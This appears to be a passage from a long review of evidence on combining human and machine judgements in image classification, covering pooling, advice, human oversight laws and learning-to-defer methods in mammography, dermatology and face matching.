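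In Sweden, two radiologists read every mammogram. The first reader alone found 77.1 per cent of cancers and raised false alarms on 3.3 per cent of healthy women. Adding the eight programs cut the false alarms to 1.5 per cent, while the share of cancers found stayed the same. The two radiologists deciding together also had a 1.5 per cent false alarm rate, but they found 83.9 per cent of cancers. On these figures, adding a second radiologist helped more than adding the eight programs, because the two radiologists found about 50 more of the 780 cancers.

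The organisers then merged the programs with the two radiologists' joint decision. False alarms rose slightly, from 1.5 to 1.9 per cent. Schaffter and colleagues think this happened because the regression had learned its weights from single radiologists, so it gave too little weight to a joint decision. The reference labels may also have favoured the radiologists. A woman counted as having cancer only if a biopsy confirmed it within a year, and biopsies tend to follow recalls. A cancer that only the programs flagged could therefore have gone unconfirmed until the next screening two years later and been counted as a false alarm.

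The machine was far better than the dermatologists at classifying skin lesions. For *Superior skin cancer classification by the combination of human and artificial intelligence* (2019), researchers trained a network on 11,444 dermoscopic images (magnified photographs of the skin). The network and 112 dermatologists from 13 German university hospitals then sorted 300 lesions into five diagnostic categories. A biopsy had established the correct diagnosis for each lesion.

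*Superior skin cancer classification by the combination of human and artificial intelligence* reports that the dermatologists chose the right category 42.94 per cent of the time and the network 81.59 per cent. The researchers merged the diagnoses using gradient boosting, a form of boosting that uses small decision trees, and took into account how certain each judge was. The merged diagnoses were right 82.95 per cent of the time, 1.36 percentage points more than the network alone, or about 4 more lesions in 300.

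On the simpler question of whether a lesion was malignant, the combination found 89 per cent of malignant lesions, up from the network's 86.1, but its specificity was 84 per cent, down from 89.2. The average of sensitivity and specificity fell by about one point. The researchers argued that the fair comparison was at equal sensitivity. With its threshold set to find 89 per cent of malignant lesions, the network had a specificity of 81.5 per cent, 2.5 points below the combination's.

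### How the gap in accuracy limits the gain

In the table, errors are missed objects for supernovae, false alarms at a fixed sensitivity for mammograms, and wrong answers for skin lesions and the faces in the 2007 study. Because these measures differ, only comparisons within a row are exact.

| Study | Test set | Merging rule | Person | Machine | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wright and colleagues | 10,908 objects | Average of scores | 45.6% | 46.7% | 23.8% |
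| Phillips and colleagues | 20 face pairs | Average of ratings | Median examiner below best network | Above median examiner | Better than two examiners |
| O'Toole and colleagues | Difficult face pairs | Fitted weights | Worse than three of seven algorithms | 6% (seven algorithms) | 0.3% |
| Schaffter and colleagues, Sweden, one reader | 68,008 women | Logistic regression | 3.3% | 7.5% | 1.5% |
| Schaffter and colleagues, United States | 25,657 women | Logistic regression | 9.5% | 23.9% | 8.0% |
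| *Superior skin cancer classification by the combination of human and artificial intelligence* | 300 lesions | Gradient boosting | 57.1% | 18.4% | 17.1% |

Pooling helped much more when the person and the machine were close in accuracy. It produced 48 per cent fewer errors than the more accurate of the two on supernovae, 16 per cent fewer on the American mammograms and 7 per cent fewer on the skin lesions.

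On the Swedish mammograms, pooling removed 55 per cent of the first reader's false alarms, even though the programs raised more than twice as many as that reader. The programs were still closer to the radiologists in ability in Sweden than in the United States, a gap that false alarm rates measure poorly. A better measure is how far apart a judge's scores for healthy and diseased cases lie, which can be calculated from sensitivity and specificity if both sets of scores follow bell curves. On that scale, the programs had about 75 per cent of the radiologists' ability in the United States and about 85 per cent in Sweden.

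The formula of Steyvers and colleagues predicts this pattern. For example, the benefit of pooling disappears as the second judge gets worse in a task with two labels where the better judge has an error rate of 10 per cent and the two judges' scores have a correlation of 0.4, as in the experiments with noisy photographs.

| Weaker judge's error | Pair's error |
|---|---|
| 10% | 6.3% |
| 15% | 8.0% |
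| 20% | 9.2% |
| 25% | 9.8% |
| 30% | 10.0% |

The gain from pooling falls to zero when the ratio of the weaker judge's ability to the stronger judge's equals the correlation between their scores. Here that ratio is about 0.4, which corresponds to an error rate of 30 per cent for the weaker judge. If the scores were uncorrelated, adding that same judge would lower the pair's error to 8.3 per cent. A much less accurate judge can therefore still provide a useful gain, but only by making very different mistakes from the stronger one.

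### What could make the gains look too large

One doubt about the Camelyon16 result was whether the team had fitted its merging rule to the test images. Wright and colleagues avoided this problem by deciding beforehand to use a plain average. They also trained a more flexible rule on their first sample, and its results on the second were typically within 1 per cent of the plain average's. Schaffter and colleagues fitted their weights on separate American data and applied them only once to each test set. The same weights then worked for single readers in another country, which is the best evidence in these studies that a fitted rule can work on new images.

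O'Toole and colleagues guarded against the problem with a jackknife, which repeatedly leaves out part of the data, fits the weights to the rest and tests them on the part left out. This keeps the face pairs used for fitting separate from those used for testing, but all the pairs still come from the same collection of photographs. The problem was harder to avoid in the skin study, because the dermatologists had judged only the 300 test lesions. Any rule fitted to their answers had to use some of those lesions. The gain was only 4 lesions, so even a slight overlap between fitting and testing could account for all of it.

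The tests may also understate human accuracy, because people often lack information they would have at work. A dermatologist in a clinic can ask how long a mole has been there, feel it and compare it with the patient's other moles. The dermatologists in the test could do none of this when they sorted photographs into five categories, so their 57 per cent error rate is not the rate at which German dermatologists misdiagnose patients. If they had been more accurate, the gap between them and the machine would have been smaller and the gain from pooling probably larger. The radiologists in Schaffter and colleagues are the exception, since their decisions came from routine practice.

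Most of the test sets also contained an unusual mix of cases. Real supernovae made up about 41 per cent of the first Supernova Hunters sample, compared with about 1 per cent of a usual night's detections, according to Wright and colleagues. O'Toole and colleagues used pairs of faces that were difficult for an older face recognition program. Selecting cases that are hard for one algorithm probably lowers other algorithms' accuracy more than people's, and so makes the human contribution look larger.

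The mix of cases can also change whether a gain is worth having. In the skin study, pooling raised sensitivity by 2.9 percentage points and lowered specificity by 5.2. Among 1,000 lesions, half of them malignant, this would mean about 15 more cancers found and 26 more false alarms. If only 5 per cent were malignant, there would be 1 or 2 more cancers found and 49 more false alarms. The contest for mammography programs avoided this difficulty by using consecutive examinations, with cancer in about 1.1 per cent of the women.

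Finally, researchers choose which combinations to test and which results to put in their titles. Phillips and colleagues paired examiners with the best of four networks, but a laboratory has to choose a program before it knows which will do best on its cases. The skin study's title calls the combination "superior", although it had lower specificity than the network at the thresholds first compared. Schaffter and colleagues, by contrast, published the comparison with two radiologists in which their combination brought no improvement. A team that left out such a comparison would appear to have found that pooling always helps, so a count of successful studies is a poor guide to how often it fails.

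### Newer studies and newer models

Researchers studying faces used to ask whether pooling helps on average, and now ask whom it helps. Phillips, Jeckeln and colleagues (2024) note in *Individual differences in fusing the face identification decisions of humans and machines* that combining two judges can improve or worsen accuracy, depending on which two they are. If the effect depends on how much the two differ in accuracy, a laboratory could use examiners' past results to decide whose judgements to pool with a program's. It would need more than 20 face pairs with known answers to measure each examiner's accuracy.

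When people and machines disagree about a mammogram, a merging rule has to choose between them, and researchers have begun to study these cases more closely. *An Exploration of Discrepant Recalls Between AI and Human Readers* (2025) drew on 1,829 examinations that 39 readers had interpreted 9,843 times in earlier studies. The researchers took cancers on which the AI and the readers had disagreed and showed them to readers again to see whether the cases had anything in common. If they did, a merging rule could use those shared features as well as confidence. The original readings came from collections with an unusually high share of cancers, so the pattern of disagreement may differ in ordinary screening.

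Some of the older studies pooled people with several machines. In both the 2007 face study and the mammography contest, combining programs reduced errors considerably even without people. Adding people reduced errors further, but comparing the full group with only the best program would have overstated people's contribution, because some of the improvement came from combining programs.

None of the gains in the table comes from a current model. The newest network dates from 2019, and the face-matching algorithms that pooled so well with people in 2007 are much older. The largest recent analysis of pooling on images, by Guo and colleagues in 2026, reused the noisy photographs from Irvine. The link between accuracy gap and gain is therefore supported in several fields, but only for earlier generations of machines. If it also holds for current ones, pooling should help less and less as a program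 improves and the people stay the same, unless the program's remaining errors become less like the people's.

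## The case against the human checker: pairs often do worse than their better member

Most working systems use advice rather than pooling, and sceptics argue that this loses much of the benefit of pooling. Suppose a program answers a yes-or-no question about 100 images and gets 5 wrong. A person checks every answer, catches 4 of the 5 errors and wrongly overrules 1 in 20 of the correct answers. That spoils between 4 and 5 of the 95 correct answers, so the error rate rises from 5 to about 5.75 per cent. If the program had made 20 errors, the same checker would have caught 16 and spoiled 4 correct answers, cutting the error rate from 20 to 8 per cent. As machines improve, a checker therefore has to wrongly overrule a smaller share of correct answers to be of any use. Pooling also depends on independent judgements, which a person who has already seen the machine's answer can no longer give.

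### What 106 experiments found

The broadest evidence for the sceptics comes from the 2024 review by Vaccaro and colleagues. They searched for experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Of 5,126 papers, 74 qualified. These described 106 experiments, many with several conditions, which gave 370 comparisons.

Vaccaro and colleagues compared pairs with the better of their two members and found an average synergy, their term for complementarity, of −0.23, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from −0.39 to −0.07. They measured it with Hedges' *g*, which divides the gap between two average scores by the spread of scores among participants. If participants' accuracy has a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, a *g* of −0.23 is a loss of 2.3 points.

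The average conceals large differences. In the table, positive numbers favour the pair.

| Comparisons | Number | Pair against the better of the two | Pair against people alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 370 | −0.23 | 0.64 |
| People better than the AI | 121 | 0.39 | 0.39 |
| AI better than people | 249 | −0.53 | 0.73 |
| Decision tasks | 336 | −0.27 | 0.65 |
| Creation tasks | 34 | 0.19 | 0.52 |
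| Yes-or-no answers | 132 | −0.53 | 0.56 |
| Choice of several categories | 180 | 0.11 | 0.70 |
| Tasks with images | 164 | 0.07 | 0.84 |

The result depended heavily on who was better alone. When people were better, the AI's advice improved their performance by 0.39, so the pair beat both. When the AI was better, its advice helped people more, by 0.73, but still left them 0.53 short of the AI alone. Together, these last two figures suggest that the AI's lead over people was about 1.26 and that advice closed a little under three-fifths of it. The losses in the review therefore don't mean that advice usually made people worse, only that the stronger machine would have done better without them.

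In a decision task, participants choose between options or give a number. In a creation task, they produce open-ended work such as a text or a picture. The difference between the two was statistically significant, although the gain on creation tasks was too small to distinguish from zero. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that creative work includes routine parts that a machine can fill in while the person supplies the ideas. In most of the decision tasks, the person and the machine each did the whole job, and the person then chose between the two answers. Image classification is a decision task of this kind.

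Yet the review found no average loss on tasks with images. The estimate was 0.07, with a confidence interval from −0.22 to 0.36, which is compatible with a modest loss or a modest gain. Pairs did much worse on yes-or-no questions, which are common in medical imaging, than on choices among several categories, but Vaccaro and colleagues do not break down the image tasks by type of answer. The results also varied far more than chance would produce. Among the decision tasks scored by accuracy, the pair beat its better member in 140 of 315 comparisons. The review shows that a human checker often reduces accuracy, but its findings are not enough to predict the result for a particular hospital or laboratory. It also provides very little evidence about pooling, because nearly all its experiments tested advice.

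Newer studies in the review had better results. *Confirmation bias* (2025), a paper on the oversight of AI systems, points out that the studies from 2022 and 2023 showed no overall effect. The average effect was −0.56 for 2020 and −0.47 for 2021, then 0.01 for 2022 and 0.11 for 2023. One possible reason is that researchers had become better at designing ways for people and AI to work together.

This improvement has not carried over to generative AI, which produces text or pictures. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, gathered 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers, nearly all of them new. Combinations of people and AI did 0.53 better than people alone, but 0.35 worse than the better of the two. The second figure comes from only 171 comparisons in 54 experiments, because most researchers still do not test the AI alone. Leaving out eight experiments with unusual results reduced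 the loss to 0.20.

AI agents searched for the papers, read them and extracted the data for this new analysis, and Vaccaro and colleagues checked only 30 papers at each stage. A second AI agent agreed with 83 per cent of the decisions about which papers to include. The analysis also leaves out conventional image classifiers, so it supports the general pattern but adds little about images.

### Fake reviews and birds

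The 2024 review includes two results from *Improving Human-AI Collaboration With Descriptions of AI Behavior* (Cabrera, Perer and Hong, 2023), which recruited 225 online workers to label 30 items each. With the AI's help, people spotting fake hotel reviews reached 69 per cent accuracy, below the AI's 73 per cent. But people identifying birds with the AI's help reached 90 per cent, better than either people or the AI alone.

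The "AI" was a set of 30 answers that the researchers had prepared, 22 right and 8 wrong. It made one mistake on 20 ordinary items and seven on the other 10, which came from two kinds on which it did badly, such as very short reviews or pairs of similar woodpeckers. The researchers told participants that the AI was 90 per cent accurate, but it was right only about 73 per cent of the time. Some participants worked alone, some saw the AI's answers, and some also saw a note whenever an item belonged to one of the two difficult kinds.

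Participants who saw these notes were more accurate than people working alone, by 14 points on reviews and 9 on birds. Without the notes, the AI's answers did not significantly improve overall accuracy on either task, and they made people worse at identifying the woodpeckers. Participants could tell the two species apart when they worked alone or had a warning, but without one, many accepted the AI's wrong answer.

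Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task than the AI are also better at judging when to trust it. That would explain the contrast between birds and reviews, but the notes may have mattered too. Someone who reads that the AI confuses two woodpeckers knows what to look for in the picture, while reading that the AI is usually wrong about short reviews doesn't help anyone judge whether a particular short review is fake.

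Even so, participants could have used the notes on reviews much better than they did. There were only two possible answers, so anyone who accepted the AI's answer on the ordinary reviews and reversed it on the flagged ones would have been right on 26 of 30, or 87 per cent, without reading any of them. Participants used their own judgement and were right on 69 per cent.

Cabrera and colleagues also tested people on satellite images. People alone were already about 90 per cent accurate, and neither the AI's answers nor the notes significantly changed overall accuracy.

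### Radiologists with an AI and a patient history

Professionals might use advice better than online workers do. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues tested this with 227 radiologists and the chest X-rays of 324 patients in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (2026; first circulated as a working paper in 2023).

The radiologists read X-rays under four conditions: with no other information, with the AI's estimated probabilities of disease, with the patient's clinical history, and with both. The history included the treating doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results. The AI, a network called CheXpert, was trained on about 224,000 chest X-rays and took only the image as input.

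Radiologists differ in skill, so the researchers had each one work under several conditions. Some read a different set of 15 cases in each condition, in random order. Radiologists at a Vietnamese hospital group read the same 60 cases in all four conditions, in four sessions at least two weeks apart so they would forget their earlier answers. Others read 50 cases without the AI and then again with it.

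The AI was more accurate than 78 per cent of the radiologists, yet its predictions did not make them more accurate on average, while patient histories did. The radiologists therefore had useful information that the AI lacked, which is the usual argument for keeping a person involved, but they failed to combine it properly with the AI's prediction.

The radiologists' estimates moved towards the AI's predictions. They became more accurate when those predictions were highly confident and less accurate when they were uncertain. The AI's advice also improved the accuracy of radiologists who were unsure and reduced that of radiologists who were confident.

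To explain this pattern, Agarwal and colleagues used a model of how people add up evidence:

log-odds of disease after seeing the AI = *b* × (evidence from the AI) + *d* × (log-odds from the radiologist's own information)

A perfect reasoner has *b* and *d* both equal to 1 and counts only the part of the AI's evidence that is new. In the version that fitted the data best, the radiologists gave the AI too little weight compared with their own information (*b* was smaller than *d*). The researchers call this automation neglect, the opposite of automation bias. The radiologists also treated the AI's prediction as independent of what they had seen themselves, although both came from the same X-ray.

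Agarwal and colleagues prove that giving the AI too little weight would, by itself, have reduced the benefit of its advice but not eliminated it. Advice can do harm when a person treats overlapping evidence as independent.

The reference labels are a limitation because most chest conditions have no definitive test. The researchers instead used the average opinion of five experienced chest specialists, who saw both the X-ray and the history. If the specialists shared a mistake with the participants, it would count in the participants' favour and against the AI. The researchers report similar results with labels constructed in other ways.

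### Counting the same evidence twice

Treating related evidence as if it were independent is often called *correlation neglect*. Suppose a patient is equally likely to be diseased or healthy before any evidence is considered. A shadow on the X-ray then favours disease by 3 to 1, while the patient's history favours health by 4 to 1. A radiologist who considers both arrives at odds of 3 to 4 for disease, or a 43 per cent chance, and correctly leans towards "healthy".

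An AI now examines the X-ray, detects the same shadow and reports a 75 per cent chance of disease, or odds of 3 to 1. The radiologist learns nothing new from this, so the estimate should stay at 43 per cent. A radiologist who treats the AI's report as independent evidence multiplies the odds by 3 again and gets 9 to 4, or 69 per cent. Giving the AI only half weight (*b* = 0.5) still results in an estimate of 57 per cent, which leads to the wrong answer, so the AI can mislead even a radiologist who underweights it.

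*A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* works out when this mistake outweighs the value of the advice. In its main model, a person and a machine each estimate a quantity by averaging many small clues. The overlap, λ, is the share of the machine's clues that the person already has. If *p*₀ stands for the information available to everyone at the start, *p*H for the person's information and *p*A for the machine's, the average squared errors are

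- person alone: 1 / (*p*₀ + *p*H)
- machine alone: 1 / (*p*₀ + *p*A)
- person with advice: 1 / *T* + 2λ*p*A / *T*², where *T* = *p*₀ + *p*H + *p*A

The last formula applies to a person who weights the machine by its accuracy but ignores the overlap between their clues. Its first term is the error the person would have if the clues were separate, and its second is the error added by the overlap. The table shows the results when *p*₀ and *p*H are both 1 and the person already has 70 per cent of the machine's clues.

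| Machine's information (*p*A) | Person alone | Machine alone | Person with advice, ignoring overlap | Person with advice, allowing for overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.500 | 0.714 | 0.514 | 0.489 |
| 1.0 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.489 | 0.459 |
| 1.4 | 0.500 | 0.417 | 0.464 | 0.416 |

In the top row, the weak machine's advice makes the person worse. In the middle row, the person and the machine are equally good, and the pair beats both. In the bottom row, the advice helps the person, but the machine would do better alone. A person who allowed for the overlap would do better than either alone in every row, though barely in the bottom one.

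In this model, advice always helps the person when they share less than half of the machine's clues. When the overlap, λ, is greater, advice helps only if *p*A is greater than (*p*₀ + *p*H)(2λ − 1), which is 0.8 in this example. Above about 1.06, the machine does best alone, so the pair beats both the person and the machine only when *p*A is between 0.8 and about 1.06. If the overlap is 75 per cent or more, the pair never beats both.

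According to the model, the overlap stays roughly constant as a machine improves, provided the machine keeps drawing on the same kinds of information. Better machines therefore eventually overtake assisted people, unless the people learn to use advice better. However, these results concern errors in estimating a quantity, and the exact thresholds would differ for classifying images. The model also assumes that people give the machine its full weight, but the radiologists did not.

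### Computer-aided detection in mammography

American radiologists adopted machine advice for breast screening long before the current generation of AI. In 1998 the US Food and Drug Administration approved the first program for computer-aided detection on mammograms. The radiologist read the mammogram first, then checked the spots the program had marked as suspicious and decided whether to change the assessment. In 2002 Medicare, the public insurance scheme for older Americans, began to pay more for mammograms read this way. By 2008 radiologists were using such programs on about three-quarters of Medicare patients' screening mammograms.

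The first large study of routine use, *Influence of Computer-Aided Detection on Performance of Screening Mammography* (Fenton and colleagues, 2007), came nine years after the approval. It examined about 429,000 mammograms from 43 facilities, seven of which had adopted the technology. At those seven, specificity fell from 90.2 to 87.2 per cent, which meant 30 more false alarms for every 1,000 healthy women, and biopsies rose by about a fifth. Sensitivity rose from 80.4 to 84.0 per cent, but chance could explain the increase. The AUC fell from 0.919 to 0.871.

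Computer-aided detection still showed no clear benefit with digital mammography and years of experience. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection* (Lehman and colleagues, 2015) compared about 496,000 mammograms read with a program and 130,000 read without one. Sensitivity was 85.3 per cent with the program and 87.3 without, and specificity was almost the same. Among radiologists who had worked both ways, sensitivity was 83.3 per cent with the program and 89.6 without.

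Neither study assigned mammograms to the two methods at random, so differences between patients or clinics may have affected the results. The technology did better as a substitute for a second reader. In a British trial that Gilbert and colleagues reported in 2008, one reader using a program found 198 of 227 cancers and two readers found 199, although the single reader recalled slightly more women.

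The programs were far less accurate than modern networks and marked many harmless spots for each cancer, so these results do not show how current AI would perform. But a plausible form of advice can spread through a health system before anyone has established that it reduces errors, as these programs did. Insurers paid for radiologists to use them whether or not they improved accuracy.

### Laws that require a human overseer

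Sceptics conclude that lawmakers should not treat human oversight as a safeguard until someone has shown that it works. Ben Green makes this case in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), which examines 41 policies. He argues that people are largely unable to perform the oversight these policies require. The policies can then do harm by making a flawed algorithm seem acceptable and by shifting blame for its mistakes from the agency that chose it to the employee who operates it.

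Green would still put checks on algorithms. Before using one, an agency would have to justify it and present evidence that the proposed form of human oversight works, and the public could review that justification. For an image classifier, suitable evidence would include the error rates of the staff alone, the program alone and the two together.

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. They should also be able to remain aware of automation bias, which the article mentions by name.

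Article 14 sets a stricter rule for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric data. At least two competent people must separately verify an identification before anyone acts on it, although the law allows exceptions in areas such as policing and border control. Two separate checks are closer to pooling than a single review is, but both people may already know whom the system identified.

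Article 14 does not require anyone to show that a system makes fewer errors with human oversight than without it. Its purpose is to reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and an overseer could do that without lowering the overall error rate, for instance by preventing rare but very harmful mistakes. But if the overseer lowers accuracy, that is still a drawback, even when the law requires an overseer.

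### Whether the person or the arrangement failed

Defenders of human involvement reply that these studies tested people in poor conditions. In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025) checked whether participants in the 74 papers from the 2024 review had a chance to learn. Participants typically worked through about 30 cases in one session, with no practice and no feedback on which answers were right. Only 10 of the 74 included conditions with such feedback. Without it, participants could hardly discover where the AI was reliable.

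Pairs did better when participants received feedback. Compared with the better of person and AI, pairs averaged 0.12 with feedback and −0.17 without it, though the difference was not quite large enough to rule out chance. The difference was larger when the AI also explained its answers, with pairs averaging 0.30 with feedback and −0.31 without it. Berger and colleagues argue that people can use an explanation properly only if they can learn when the AI tends to be right.

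This evidence is suggestive but thin. The figure of 0.30 comes from only 24 comparisons, and no study in the review had varied feedback while keeping everything else the same. Berger and colleagues also found, in three studies with records of each answer, that people learned to follow a better AI more closely when they had informative signals. Following it more closely brings their accuracy nearer to the AI's but does not by itself make them more accurate than the AI. In medicine, feedback is often slow or missing. A radiologist who clears a mammogram may not learn of a missed cancer for years.

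Defenders of the human checker have firmer evidence that people hold useful information. Patient histories improved the radiologists' diagnoses, and in the pooling experiments with noisy photographs, combining answers by formula improved accuracy even when the people were less accurate than the machine. When the machine's answer is given as advice, accuracy is lost when the person has to judge, case by case, how much that answer adds. Agarwal and colleagues would currently send most cases to either a radiologist alone or the AI alone, but they estimate that if radiologists weighed the AI's answers correctly, it would be best to give many more cases to a radiologist with AI assistance.

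## The case for dividing the images between person and machine

Agarwal and colleagues would send most chest X-rays to either a radiologist or the AI, which is a form of deferral. Supporters of deferral want a rule that assigns each image to either a person or a machine, so that the person has fewer images to read and no machine answer to weigh.

Unlike deferral, pooling saves no work, because a radiologist still has to read every mammogram. Leibig, Brehmer and colleagues (2022) call this a major drawback of merging methods in *Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening*. But a deferral rule must choose between person and machine before the person has looked at the image. A perfect pooling formula with the same information about the image would also have the person's answer, and could ignore it when it was no use. In theory, then, deferral can at best equal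 perfect pooling in accuracy. It is attractive because it saves labour and avoids the mistakes people make with advice.

### The deferral rule

For a given image, let *m* be the probability that the machine's answer is right and *h* the probability that the person's would be. If the machine keeps the image, the expected number of errors is 1 − *m*. If the person takes it, the number is 1 − *h*. The total over all images is the sum of these terms, and the choice on one image does not affect the others, so the lowest total comes from making the better choice each time:

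hand the image to the person when *h* > *m*

With *m* at 0.7 and *h* at 0.9, handing over saves one error in every five such images.

Deferring to a person also takes up that person's time. *Realizable H-Consistent and Bayes-Consistent Loss Functions for Learning to Defer* (2024) sets the cost of deferring at α for each error by the expert plus a fixed β for each consultation. If α is 1, the image goes to the person only if *h* − *m* > β. A clinic willing to accept one more error to save 20 readings would set β at 0.05, and the machine would then keep an image if the person were only 3 percentage points more likely to be right.

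It is difficult to estimate *m* and *h* for a new image. A calibrated classifier's confidence is an estimate of *m*. The simplest rule assumes that the person is equally accurate on every image, so *h* is the person's overall accuracy. If the person is right 85 per cent of the time, the machine classifies every image on which its confidence is at least 85 per cent and passes the rest to the person.

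Suppose a machine with 12 per cent error and a person with 15 per cent error both classify the same 1,000 images. The table gives three hypothetical versions of the person, each making 150 errors.

| Machine's confidence | Images | Machine's errors | Person's errors, version A | Version B | Version C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 98% | 600 | 12 | 90 | 48 | 24 |
| 90% | 200 | 20 | 30 | 32 | 26 |
| 56% | 200 | 88 | 30 | 70 | 100 |
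| All | 1,000 | 120 | 150 | 150 | 150 |

At a threshold of 85 per cent, the person gets the 200 images in the third row, and the machine makes 32 errors on the other 800. In version A, the person makes 30 errors on the 200 images, so the pair's error rate is 6.2 per cent. In version B, the images that are hard for the machine are also harder for the person, and the pair's error rate is 10.2 per cent. In version C, the pair's error rate is 13.2 per cent, which is worse than the machine alone, because the person classifies only half of the 200 images correctly and the machine would have classified 56 per cent of them correctly.

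A confidence threshold treats these versions the same way because it uses only the person's average. It can also err in the other direction, by leaving an image with the machine when the person would have done better. This happens if the machine is 90 per cent confident about a kind of image the person almost never gets wrong. A good rule therefore needs an estimate of *h* that varies from image to image.

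### Learning to defer

Early programs that could decline to answer did not take into account who would answer instead. In *rejection learning*, the designer fixes a penalty for declining, and the program declines whenever its expected error is larger than the penalty, which amounts to using the confidence threshold. In *Predict Responsibly* (2017), Madras and colleagues replaced the fixed penalty with the actual errors of the decision-maker who would take over, and called the method *learning to defer*. They compared the two methods with three types of decision-maker. At each rate of deferral, learning to defer gave more accurate results, and the best versions outperformed both the decision-maker and an ordinary classifier.

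Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, gave the method a firmer mathematical basis. Their system consists of a classifier and a *rejector*, which decides whether to hand an image to the expert. They train both to minimise the pair's total errors, counting the machine's errors on the images it keeps and the expert's errors on the rest. This requires the true label of each training image and a record of what the expert decided.

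A network cannot learn from that count directly, because a tiny change to its settings usually leaves the count unchanged and so gives no hint of which way to go. Mozannar and Sontag therefore use a smooth substitute, known as a surrogate loss, which extends the standard one for training classifiers. In its simplest form, the network has one output for each label plus an additional output for "defer". All the outputs add up to one, and training minimises

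−log *p*(true label) − *e* · log *p*(defer)

where *e* is 1 if the expert got the image right and 0 otherwise. Every training image pushes up the output for its true label. An image that the expert got right also pushes up "defer".

This leads to the rule derived above. Among images that look alike to the network, let *q* be the probability that a given label is correct, and *h* the probability that the expert is right. The loss is lowest when the output for each label is *q*/(1 + *h*) and the output for "defer" is *h*/(1 + *h*). "Defer" is then the highest output exactly when *h* is greater than the largest *q*, which is the machine's own probability of being right.

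A photograph might have a 0.55 probability of showing a wolf, 0.40 of showing a husky and 0.05 of showing something else. If the person gets such photographs right 80 per cent of the time, the machine's outputs settle at 0.31 for wolf, 0.22 for husky, 0.03 for the rest and 0.44 for "defer". "Defer" is highest, so the photograph goes to the person. If the person is right only half the time, the outputs settle at 0.37 for wolf, 0.27 for husky, 0.03 for the rest and 0.33 for "defer", so the machine answers "wolf".

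A surrogate with this property is *consistent*, meaning that minimising it leads to the best possible rule if there are enough data and the network is flexible enough to represent that rule. Real networks and datasets are limited, so consistency is a reason to prefer one training method to another, but it does not guarantee a particular error rate. *Realizable H-Consistent and Bayes-Consistent Loss Functions for Learning to Defer* is part of later work on guarantees that still hold when the choice of models is restricted.

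### Why a less accurate classifier can make a better partner

Training the classifier and the routing rule together also changes the classifier. Its errors on images that go to the person don't add to the pair's errors, so training can focus on the other images. Suppose that 50 of 100 photographs show dog breeds that look alike, which the person finds hard, and 50 show crowded scenes, which the person finds easy. The error counts below are again invented.

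| | Similar breeds | Crowded scenes | Alone | With the person taking the crowded scenes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 20 | 2 | 22 | |
| Classifier trained to be accurate alone | 6 | 6 | 12 | 8 |
| Classifier trained for the pair | 2 | 15 | 17 | 4 |

The second classifier makes 5 more errors than the first when it works alone, but the pair makes half as many errors with the second as with the first. A buyer who compared only how accurate the classifiers are alone would choose the wrong one. The second classifier is also the riskier purchase, because if the person is away or the routing breaks down, its 15 errors on crowded scenes end up in the results.

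Wilder, Horvitz and Kamar (2020), in *Learning to Complement Humans*, trained models in this way for one task in scientific discovery and one in medical diagnosis. They focused the training on cases that people find difficult, and had the system request human input on cases that were difficult for the machine. In both tasks, the teams outperformed people alone and machines alone. According to the summary in *The State of AI Ethics Report (October 2020)*, joint training matters most for models of limited capacity. A small model is bound to make some errors, so it helps to choose which cases it gets wrong. A large network that could learn both kinds of photograph well would gain less from joint training.

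Bansal and colleagues reach a similar conclusion in *Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?* (2020), where the person does the routing, seeing the AI's recommendation and either accepting it or solving the problem unaided. Such a person benefits only from recommendations that are safe to accept. Raising the machine's accuracy from 50 to 60 per cent on cases the person will solve anyway adds nothing, while a small loss of reliability on the cases the person accepts makes the team's decisions noticeably worse. They argue that predictable performance may be worth a slight sacrifice in accuracy. They trained models to maximise the expected value of the team's decisions, allowing for the person's skill and the seriousness of mistakes, and improved results on several real datasets. These gains depend on their model of what the person will do, which may not describe a tired radiologist.

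### Two thresholds for mammograms

Breast screening suits deferral because nearly all mammograms are normal and many are easy to recognise as normal. A program could clear the obvious ones and leave the rest to a radiologist. But if it clears many, it will also clear some cancers, which the radiologist will then never see. Leibig and colleagues note that in earlier studies, this kind of sorting reduced sensitivity by an unacceptable amount.

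They added a second threshold to their program, which gives each examination a score between 0 and 1. A score below the lower threshold means "normal", and no radiologist reads the examination. A score above the upper threshold means "suspicious" and triggers what they call a safety net. Everything in between goes to the radiologist, who doesn't see the program's assessment. The safety net can catch cancers that a radiologist would have missed, and these can make up for the cancers that the program wrongly clears.

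Leibig and colleagues had about 1.2 million examinations from eight German screening sites. They developed the program on data from six sites and used the other two for the most demanding test, which included 2,793 cancers and 80,058 normal examinations. Since cancers were over-represented, they reweighted the results to match ordinary screening. The last two columns of the table convert their percentages into errors among 10,000 women, assuming that 60 have cancer.

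| Judge | Sensitivity | Specificity | Cancers missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One radiologist | 87.2% | 93.4% | 8 | 656 |
| Program alone | 84.6% | 91.3% | 9 | 865 |
| Deferral | 89.8% | 94.3% | 6 | 567 |

The program was worse than the radiologist on both measures, but having it defer to the radiologist when it was unsure gave better results than either alone. The radiologist would also not have needed to read the 63 per cent of examinations that the program correctly cleared. This was possible because the program performed much better on the examinations where it was confident, with an AUC of 0.982, compared with 0.951 over the whole test set.

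A clinic can adjust the two thresholds to suit its priorities. With one pair of settings, the program correctly cleared 73.8 per cent of examinations and specificity rose to 95.9 per cent, while sensitivity was about the same as the radiologist's. With another, the program cleared only 44.5 per cent, and together it and the radiologist found 93.3 per cent of cancers but raised more false alarms than the radiologist did alone.

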